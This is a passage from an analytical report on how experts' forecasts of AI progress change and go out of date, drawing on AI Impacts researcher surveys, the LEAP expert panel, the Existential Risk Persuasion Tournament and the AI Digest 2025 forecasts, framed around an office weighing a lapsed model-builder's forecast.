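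A low calibration score does not by itself mean that an expert is out of date. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies scored below 0.05, and most of them were presumably still working in their fields. The score also ignores the direction of errors. An expert with 5, 4, 1 and 0 true answers in the four ranges, from lowest to highest, would get the same 0.0003 as Ruth despite having overestimated progress. An expert's knowledge looks out of date when most of the misses are toward past values.

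Prices tend to fall, so an out-of-date expert will guess too high on them but too low on test scores. In a set that mixes the two, the misses fall on both sides of the true answers and look like ordinary overconfidence. The office should swap high and low misses on the price questions before counting, so that every miss caused by old information lands on the same side.

The questions also need to be reasonably independent. The calibration formula treats ten questions as ten separate chances to be right, but scores on AI tests often rise together. If Ruth has never used a reasoning model, that one gap in her knowledge could produce five misses, and 0.0003 would overstate the evidence against her. Asking about prices, computer chips and business use as well as test scores would help.

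An expert can know the current state of AI and still forecast badly. A journalist who reads every company announcement might beat both Ruth and the active researcher on these questions without knowing whether progress will speed up or slow down. In the forecasting tournaments, past accuracy became a better guide than knowledge tests once enough questions had resolved. A bad result on a quiz about current AI is therefore more useful than a good one, because it shows that the expert is starting from the wrong place, while a good result shows only that the starting point is right.

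Cooke's method requires that experts not know the answers, but they can look up most current scores and prices on public web pages. In an online survey, the quiz would mainly measure who searched for the answers. The office could interview people without a computer in front of them, or use results that nobody has published yet. Burgman and colleagues took some of their questions from experiments awaiting publication, and an AI testing organisation might be willing to share its unreleased scores. Questions that resolve in the next few weeks can't be looked up either, and they test forecasting as well as knowledge.

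However, a careful forecaster should look things up, and the office has no reason to prevent it once the quiz is over. EFSA recommends asking seed questions separately and revealing their answers before the main question when they contain information crucial to it, as questions about current AI scores clearly do. The office could also ask for Ruth's forecast both before and after the quiz. The change would suggest how much an old baseline value had distorted her first forecast.

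Once Ruth has seen the answers, though, her quiz result should not determine her weight, because the office has just given her the information she lacked. Short-range forecasts, made by the whole panel after the same briefing, would be a better basis for weights. Ten of them could resolve within a couple of months. A consistent gap in accuracy between current and former model-builders would be some evidence of how much lapsed practice reduces accuracy, though people who leave may differ from those who stay in other ways. Until the results arrive, the office can give everyone equal weight and pool their full ranges, which produced most of the gain in the 49 studies.

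## Surveys of AI researchers repeated over the years

Test questions can show how current one expert is, but measuring how quickly a whole field's forecasts go out of date requires asking the same questions again a few years later. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, put nearly identical questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The answers to the main questions can't be scored yet, but the surveys show how far the field's forecasts have moved and whether researchers with long careers answer differently from newcomers.

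### Who gets an invitation

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the fullest account in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023, they tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). They wrote to about 20,000 people, offered each $50, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. In 2022, they wrote to half of those who had published at two of the conferences the year before, and 738 people, or 17%, replied. The 2016 survey used the same two conferences and got 352 replies, a rate of 21% according to Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

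Inviting only people who published the year before excludes anyone who left research long ago, but it is a fairly loose recency filter. A paper from 2022 may describe work done in 2021, and its authors may include a professor who only supervised. If Ruth's last paper came out in 2023, she would have been eligible under this rule in 2024, after she had stopped building models.

The filter also excludes some of the people whose knowledge is most current, such as a researcher who trains the largest models at a company but publishes nothing. Invited researchers who worked in industry were less likely to reply, and their share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents.

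Only 7.6% of the respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the main question, which was when machines would reach human level. Most were therefore up to date in their own research but had no special knowledge of AI timelines.

### How three answers become one date

The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines outdo human workers at every task. Grace and colleagues asked it in two ways, and assigned people to one or the other at random:

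- half gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible;
- half gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Either way, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047.

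The year 2047 is when the researchers' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, though Sarma and colleagues, like many others, call it the median estimate. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, although neither researcher thinks the chance is 50%.

The method of analysis can change a survey's forecast a lot. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers by taking the median probability for each year and merging the HLMI question with a similar one about occupations. The 50% date became 2073. Most of the change came from the merging and the median, since a better-fitting family of curves made little difference. Adamczewski also shows that the researchers disagreed widely about 2048, with a quarter giving a chance below 1% and another quarter giving one above 60%.

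### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The similar question was about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the combined forecasts from each survey.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
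| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT. A rule that takes a fixed percentage off a forecast for each year of its age fits this pattern poorly. A typical forecast from 2016 was still typical in 2022, but a typical one from the summer of 2022 was thirteen years later than the field's by October 2023.

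The forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, so there was no steady trend to extrapolate. The 2022 forecast is based on answers from only 202 people, which may explain some of the swing.

The larger sample in 2023 doesn't explain the change. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with the other respondents, and the two groups' forecast dates for HLMI differed by about three months.

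### The effect of wording

The wording of the question changed the forecasts even more than the fourteen months between surveys did. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, at about 2040. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, at about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

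Answers to the two questions about human-level performance differed by even more. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the dates given for a 50% chance of each were almost 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of obstacles.

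Wording can't have caused the thirteen-year shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023, because Grace and colleagues used both versions of the question in both years. Among respondents who had to name a year, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was about 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. Even the longer of the two expected waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years found by combining both versions in 2022.

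The shift is therefore probably real, but the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. If Ruth's 2024 workshop asked for a year and the office now asks for probabilities, her answer could move by more than a decade even if her views haven't changed. The office should ask her again using the workshop's wording before it concludes anything from the difference.

### Why missed news is not enough

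If a forecaster is out of date only about the current level of AI, their forecast will be late by the age of their information. A researcher who ignored AI completely between the two surveys and then caught up would therefore move their date for HLMI by fourteen months, but the field's date moved eleven times as far.

The thirteen-year shift is too large to have come from researchers who were already behind in 2022 and caught up all at once because of ChatGPT. They would have to have been about thirteen years behind, and no one publishing at a leading conference in 2021 believed that AI was still where it had been in 2009.

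Catching up should also move every date by roughly the same number of years, but the changes varied widely. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48, while the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved an average of one year earlier. The proportional changes were much more similar. Measured from 2023, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 (35%), and the wait for full automation fell from 141 years to 93 (34%). For the narrower tasks, a common answer in 2022 was 2027, which was four years away in 2023. Cutting that wait by a third would move the date a little over one year, close to the average change.

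A change in the expected pace of progress would produce this pattern. If progress is one and a half times as fast as people had thought, every wait shrinks by a third, so the most distant dates move the most. The same pattern would appear if researchers had decided that a third of the remaining obstacles weren't really obstacles. In either case, they changed their view of how the field advances, and the latest test scores alone would not have been enough reason to do so.

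Some evidence goes against this account. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time there. The share answering "second half" rose only from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, below the 67% recorded in 2016. But the question covers a whole career, so one remarkable year might not change the answer. It's also hard to believe that people had a careful model of progress when they gave dates almost 70 years apart for nearly the same event. Some may just have felt that everything was a third closer.

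Ruth left her company two months after the 2023 survey closed, so her view of the field probably includes the revision that followed ChatGPT but no later ones.

### Milestones that had already happened

The narrower tasks show more directly what active researchers didn't know. Alexander graded 32 of them about a year after the 2022 survey and counted nine that AI had achieved earlier than the respondents expected. The dates in the table are medians.

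| Task | Achieved | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the web | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
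| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI had already done three of the tasks that respondents to the 2022 survey predicted were years away. For example, the program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, but the typical respondent in 2022 didn't expect AI to do this until 2027. Grace had kept such tasks on the list so that the questions would match those in the 2016 survey.

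Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so looked for a stricter meaning. Alexander therefore points to five other tasks, which ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these tasks to take between four and ten years, about as long as everything else on the list.

The count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it sounds, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and no task could have been late when Alexander did the grading. A better test is how many tasks arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. If the respondents were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever arrive that early. Alexander counts eight within about a year, though the grading was partly a matter of opinion.

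These people had published at a leading conference the year before, but their recent research had not kept their general knowledge of AI up to date. Specialisation probably explains much of this. Each person answered questions about only a few tasks, chosen at random, and someone who works on computer vision has little reason to follow poker programs. An office that gives a forecaster extra weight for recent hands-on work should therefore check that the work is closely related to the question. Ruth's 2023 knowledge of language models may still be a better basis for a forecast about software projects than a roboticist's work from last month.

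The 2016 respondents did better on most of these nine tasks even though their forecasts were six years older. The comparison is biased in their favor because it leaves out tasks they expected AI to master too soon, such as beating the best Angry Birds players by 2020. Still, the newer forecast was clearly worse for poker and school essays.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Someone who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard task will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022, so the later forecast is more recent but contains no new information. Across the 32 tasks, the median forecast moved three years later over those six years, halfway between the zero expected if respondents kept the same date and the six expected if they kept the same wait.

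### Veterans and newcomers

Comparing respondents within a single survey can test whether experience makes much difference to forecasts. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by how long they had worked in their field, and again by how often other researchers had cited them. Neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. Time in the field also made little difference to how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was.

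The groups were small, with 36 to 65 people in each of the four groups by time in the field and 53 to 63 in each group by citations. In Adamczewski's figures, people who had to name a year typically put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, and about 70% of answers lay between 10 and 50 years. Given that spread, a rough estimate is that the typical answers of two groups of 50 would have to differ by about a third, say 20 years against 27, for the difference to be statistically significant. A difference of five years could easily go unnoticed.

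Where respondents had studied seemed to matter more. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the rest, and a gap in the same direction appeared in all three surveys.

These results don't test stale expertise, because everyone in the sample had published the year before. They compare active researchers with long careers to active researchers with short ones, and leave out someone like Ruth, who has a long career but no recent work. Two groups can also give the same date and both be wrong, so similar forecasts don't imply similar accuracy. The results do count against the simple idea that veterans as a group still hold the expectations of slower progress they formed when they were young.

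### What came after 2023

*FAQ* (Grace, 2025), posted in October 2025, described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", and it was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog the following May. The newest published dates in the series are therefore from October 2023, as old as Ruth's hands-on experience.

Grace mentions a 2025 study by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger than the 2023 survey, but only 4% of the people contacted took part. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, so it doesn't give the office a newer date for HLMI.

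A search for later surveys can also turn up old ones with new dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. A copy went online in August 2025, but the respondents had answered in 2012 and 2013. Their forecast dates look surprisingly similar to those from 2023, although the experts and the question were different.

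### Asking the same people again

Most respondents to each AI Impacts survey were new. By Alexander's count, only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. A change in the average forecast between surveys could therefore come from people changing their minds or from different people answering.

The HLMI date probably moved from 2060 to 2047 mostly because researchers changed their minds, but the surveys can't prove it. In principle, newcomers alone could have caused the shift. If 100 researchers average 2060 and 100 new ones join with an average of 2034, the combined average is 2047 without anyone changing their mind. But the field would have had to double in fourteen months, with newcomers expecting HLMI 26 years earlier than everyone else, and the comparison by time in the field shows no sign of that.

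A panel, which returns to the same people, can. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. It planned to put new questions to the panel every month for three years, repeat many of them, and score the answers as events resolve. In late 2025, the panel had:

- 76 computer scientists, more than half of them professors;
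- 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of them at five leading companies;
- 68 economists;
- 119 specialists in AI policy;
- 60 superforecasters;
- about 1,400 members of the public.

Many of these experts have never built an AI model, but their forecasts were much like those of people who probably have. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on each suitable question, and 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. As with the AI Impacts subgroups, this measures whether the groups agreed, not whether they were accurate. The comparison also can't isolate people who train the most advanced models, because most of the industry group worked elsewhere.

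The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The first repeated question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate an expected level.

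| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to everyone moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Superforecasters moved about twice as far and closed roughly half of the gap between themselves and the experts. They may have had more to correct, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had.

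Individual answers changed more than these averages suggest. About 15% of the 264 (some 40 people) raised the level of effect they expected by more than a point, and 11% (29 people) lowered it by more than a point. Two separate samples would have shown only the small net rise. Some of the movement may be noise, because people asked the same hard question twice seldom give the same number. To measure the noise, the institute would have to repeat a question after a few days, before any real news.

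A panel also measures the average change more precisely. If answers have a standard deviation σ and n people respond each time, the variance of the change in the average is:

- 2σ² ÷ n with a new sample each time;
- 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ n with the same people, where ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers.

With a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, 264 panelists would measure a change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,320.

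### The panel's dates for AGI

In spring 2026, the institute also asked when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance before 2100, and their median date was 2047.

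The condition makes these dates earlier than unconditional ones would be. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. For the experts, that is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which gives a date of about 2057.

The question's wording, however, pushes the dates later. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue for five years about whether it has arrived should answer 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, makes a similar complaint about an earlier LEAP question on rapid progress by 2030, because it covered what panelists would say and not what would happen. The institute corrected its description of the result but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

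The 2047 date in the 2023 survey and the 2050 date in the 2026 panel come from different people answering differently worded questions, so the later date is not good evidence that experts have become more cautious. LEAP's definition of AGI also leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, so it should be easier to reach than HLMI. LEAP's results can't show whether its members' AGI dates are moving until the institute repeats the question.

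The next two waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits. The spring answers may already be dated, because before that wave closed, a new model had nearly reached the panel's median forecast for the end of the year on METR's tests.

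A smaller group has revised its dates since then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI systems will be good enough for a company to prefer them to its entire human research staff. Until recently, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. In November 2026, they all thought it likely to happen during 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Their dates moved a long way in a short time because METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. The events of 2023 seem to have had a similar effect on the dates given by researchers in general.

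### What a panel could reveal about lapsed practice

A panel like LEAP could come closer than any existing study to measuring how experts' forecasts change when they stop doing the work. Some of its members will leave model-building for management or policy over the three years. The institute could ask all members each year when they last trained a model, then compare how forecasts change among those who leave and those who stay. The earlier forecasts of each person who leaves would serve as a baseline, much as each surgeon's usual results did in the Pennsylvania study. With enough resolved questions, the institute could also compare changes in accuracy.

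The AI Impacts surveys draw a new sample of recent authors each time, so their respondents stay about equally close to research from one survey to the next. LEAP's panel is fixed, so its members will have had three more years to drift away from hands-on work by 2028, unless the institute replaces some of them. Answering questions about AI every month may also keep them better informed than other experts who have stopped doing hands-on work, so the panel could understate how quickly those experts' knowledge goes out of date.

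Neither kind of survey shows that a revised forecast is better than the one it replaced. People revise because they have learned something, but also because they are following colleagues or overreacting to an impressive product. If HLMI arrives in 2060, the 2023 survey will have replaced a correct forecast from 2022 with one that was thirteen years too early. So if Ruth still gives a date ten years later than her colleagues do, the office knows that she hasn't revised her forecast as they have, and it should ask her why before deciding that she is the one who is wrong.

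## Forecasts of AI progress that have been scored

Three projects have collected AI forecasts whose outcomes are now known or nearly known. Their published results show how far experts, superforecasters and enthusiasts missed, and how much an old starting figure contributed to the errors, but don't separate people by how long ago they last built a model.

### What experts expected in 2022

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is best known for its estimates of the risk of human extinction. The tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI outcomes, three of which are scores on standard tests of language models. The table shows the probability each group gave to each outcome.

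| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

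The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, so knowing the subject helped. But if each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, both groups did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The experts averaged 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82.

A weighted average of the two groups' Olympiad forecasts can't exceed the experts' 8.6%, so no weighting could have made the forecast accurate. Extremizing, which helped on geopolitical questions, would have made the forecast worse. With an exponent of 3, it turns 8.6% into less than 0.1%.

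If an office had started with equal weights and updated them after each outcome, as in the fixed-share method but without the sharing step, the experts would have 65 times the superforecasters' weight after four questions. That is far too much, because the four outcomes aren't independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which probably raised all four results. Counting them as a single outcome gives the experts about three times the superforecasters' weight, or 74% of the total.

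The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Perhaps specialists in any technology tend to expect fast progress, and in AI they turned out to be right.

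Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two rules, which need no expertise, of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat assuming that the trend would continue.

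The two rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI tests, so the office can't replace AI experts with rules like these. But it could compare any expert's forecast with the trend. If Ruth expects slower progress than the trend implies, she should be able to give a reason, and the office can check whether that reason still holds.

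Everyone in the tournament made their forecasts within the same few months, so the age of the forecasts can't explain the difference between the groups. Ruth was still training models then and would have counted as a current expert. Someone with current knowledge can evidently still make a large underestimate when forecasting three years ahead.

### A young crowd forecasting one year ahead

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website with a monthly newsletter, invited people to forecast AI progress up to the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the 421 responses.

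The respondents had selected themselves, mostly after seeing the survey on the social network X or in the newsletter. About 27% had no professional or academic experience in AI, nearly 60% had five years or less, and about 15% had more. They expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad.

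| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

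The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a little too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the reported result was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher.

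Respondents' written reasons offer two explanations for the miss on Cybench. Some never extrapolated the existing trend and just said the test looked hard. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

Over a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of good calibration than it sounds, because many people can be right or wrong together on one question.

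Respondents did worse at forecasting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The survey asked whether each of four ratings would rise. OpenAI dropped the rating for persuasion, so that question couldn't be scored, and the other three ratings all rose. The median respondent had given a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The average Brier score for the three is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time.

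The AI Digest crowd predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the tournament's experts did, but that doesn't show that junior forecasters beat senior ones, because predicting a score one year ahead is much easier than predicting one three years ahead.

### Forecasts that started from an old figure

Some AI Digest respondents who gave low forecasts had reasoned from an outdated benchmark score. The survey first listed 55.0%, achieved by an Amazon coding agent, as the best score on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 model then reached 71.7%, but the organisers did not update the reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened.

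The old figure probably made the median more accurate. The median of 88% was too high, and it would have been higher still if everyone had started from 71.7%. The old information partly offset the forecasters' optimism, so anyone who looked only at the final error would have missed both mistakes.

Much the same happened with FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was around 10% above. The overall median looks nearly perfect partly because it combines the two groups of forecasts. Forecasters also had reason to be cautious about the 24% figure, because it came from OpenAI's internal testing. In Epoch AI's own data, which was used to resolve the question, o3's highest score was about 18.7%.

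Some people answered the survey before o3 arrived and others after, which also allows a rough comparison between people with older and newer information. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project's staff, ranked 41st of 413 respondents overall and eighth among the 138 who answered before o3. The top 41 therefore included 8 of the 138 earlier respondents (6%) and 33 of the 275 later ones (12%).

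A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty. The later respondents may also have differed in other ways, and they had seen whatever else happened in those weeks. But this is one of the few cases where forecasts on the same questions can be divided by how old the forecasters' information was, and those with newer information were about twice as likely to finish near the top.

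The most striking error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income expressed as a yearly total) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December 2024, the true figure was about $6.4 billion.

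How much of the $14.4 billion error a current figure would have removed depends on how people used the old one.

| How the forecaster used the starting figure | Forecast from $6.4 billion | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied it by 3.4, as the median forecast implies | $21.8 billion | 40% |
| Multiplied it by 3, the top of a range that many respondents mentioned | $19.2 billion | 22% |
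| Knew that it was from August and allowed for growth since then | About $16 billion | None |

The middle row is Epoch AI's calculation. In the bottom row, the forecaster has already corrected the old figure. Growth from $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion in four months is about 2.5-fold a year, and another year at that pace would bring $6.4 billion to $16 billion.

At least 60% of the error remains in every row, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold during 2025 and the typical respondent expected much less. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result. The outdated revenue level caused some of the error, but the wrong growth rate caused more, as in the earlier example of an expert who was a year behind.

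Professional organisers can also give forecasters out-of-date figures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's members saw a baseline of 2% for the share of US work hours in which people used generative AI. A newer version of that research gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. A panelist who reached 18% by multiplying 2% by nine should now say 37%, but one who just thought 18% was plausible has no reason to change. An organiser who discovers an out-of-date baseline therefore can't correct the forecasts by formula and has to ask the panelists again.

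### Short-range questions on the expert panel

In late 2025, LEAP's members also forecast the best score that any model would get on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%, the level that the median expert had expected for 2030.

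The jump is less dramatic than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the article. GPT-5.2 solved five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 58%. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems out of 15.

The problems also change over time, and one good result on any set is enough to raise the final answer. When many models take a small test, at least one is likely to score well by chance. Someone who runs such tests at work would know this and might forecast a higher score without expecting faster progress in AI.

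In spring 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon a model would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. This is a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute gave them a baseline of 1.5 hours, which was current when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

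The panel's forecast started from an up-to-date level but implied slow growth. To go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every 216 days. That is longer than both of METR's doubling times for 50% success, 196 and 131 days. If the 131-day doubling time also applied at 80% success, the horizon would reach 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

The panel's longer-range forecasts look even slower. The median expert gave a 50% chance that models would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the 3.1 hours reached in May 2026, so models would get there by early November 2026 at METR's faster pace and by the end of January 2027 at its slower one. The experts' two medians can both be right only if progress after 2026 slows to about one doubling every three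 years.

The gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours means little by itself, because the measurements are rough. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%, which would have put the May figure above every group's median. The doubling of the best measured horizon in 18 days is more worrying, because the panel had expected that to take most of the year. Timing partly explains this, since horizons rise in steps when METR tests a new model.

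Cotra had a good recent record (third in the AI Digest survey) and knew the subject well, but her January 2026 forecast had the same fault as the panel's.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP's members forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

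The first two numbers are close to what a person would get by ignoring AI. If solutions keep arriving at random at the historical rate of one every 25 years, the chance of another is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Many people who gave low odds mentioned the historical record, but they also tended to doubt that the current type of model could produce original mathematics. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

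People who gave high odds often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for how fluids move, and the estimated time to a solution was a year to a year and a half.

OpenAI solved it first, in September 2026. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's system of up to 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Anthropic's model Claude made a crucial suggestion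 late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

Murphy and colleagues set their own rules for LEAP's question. The answer is yes only if, by the deadline, there is a credible report from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

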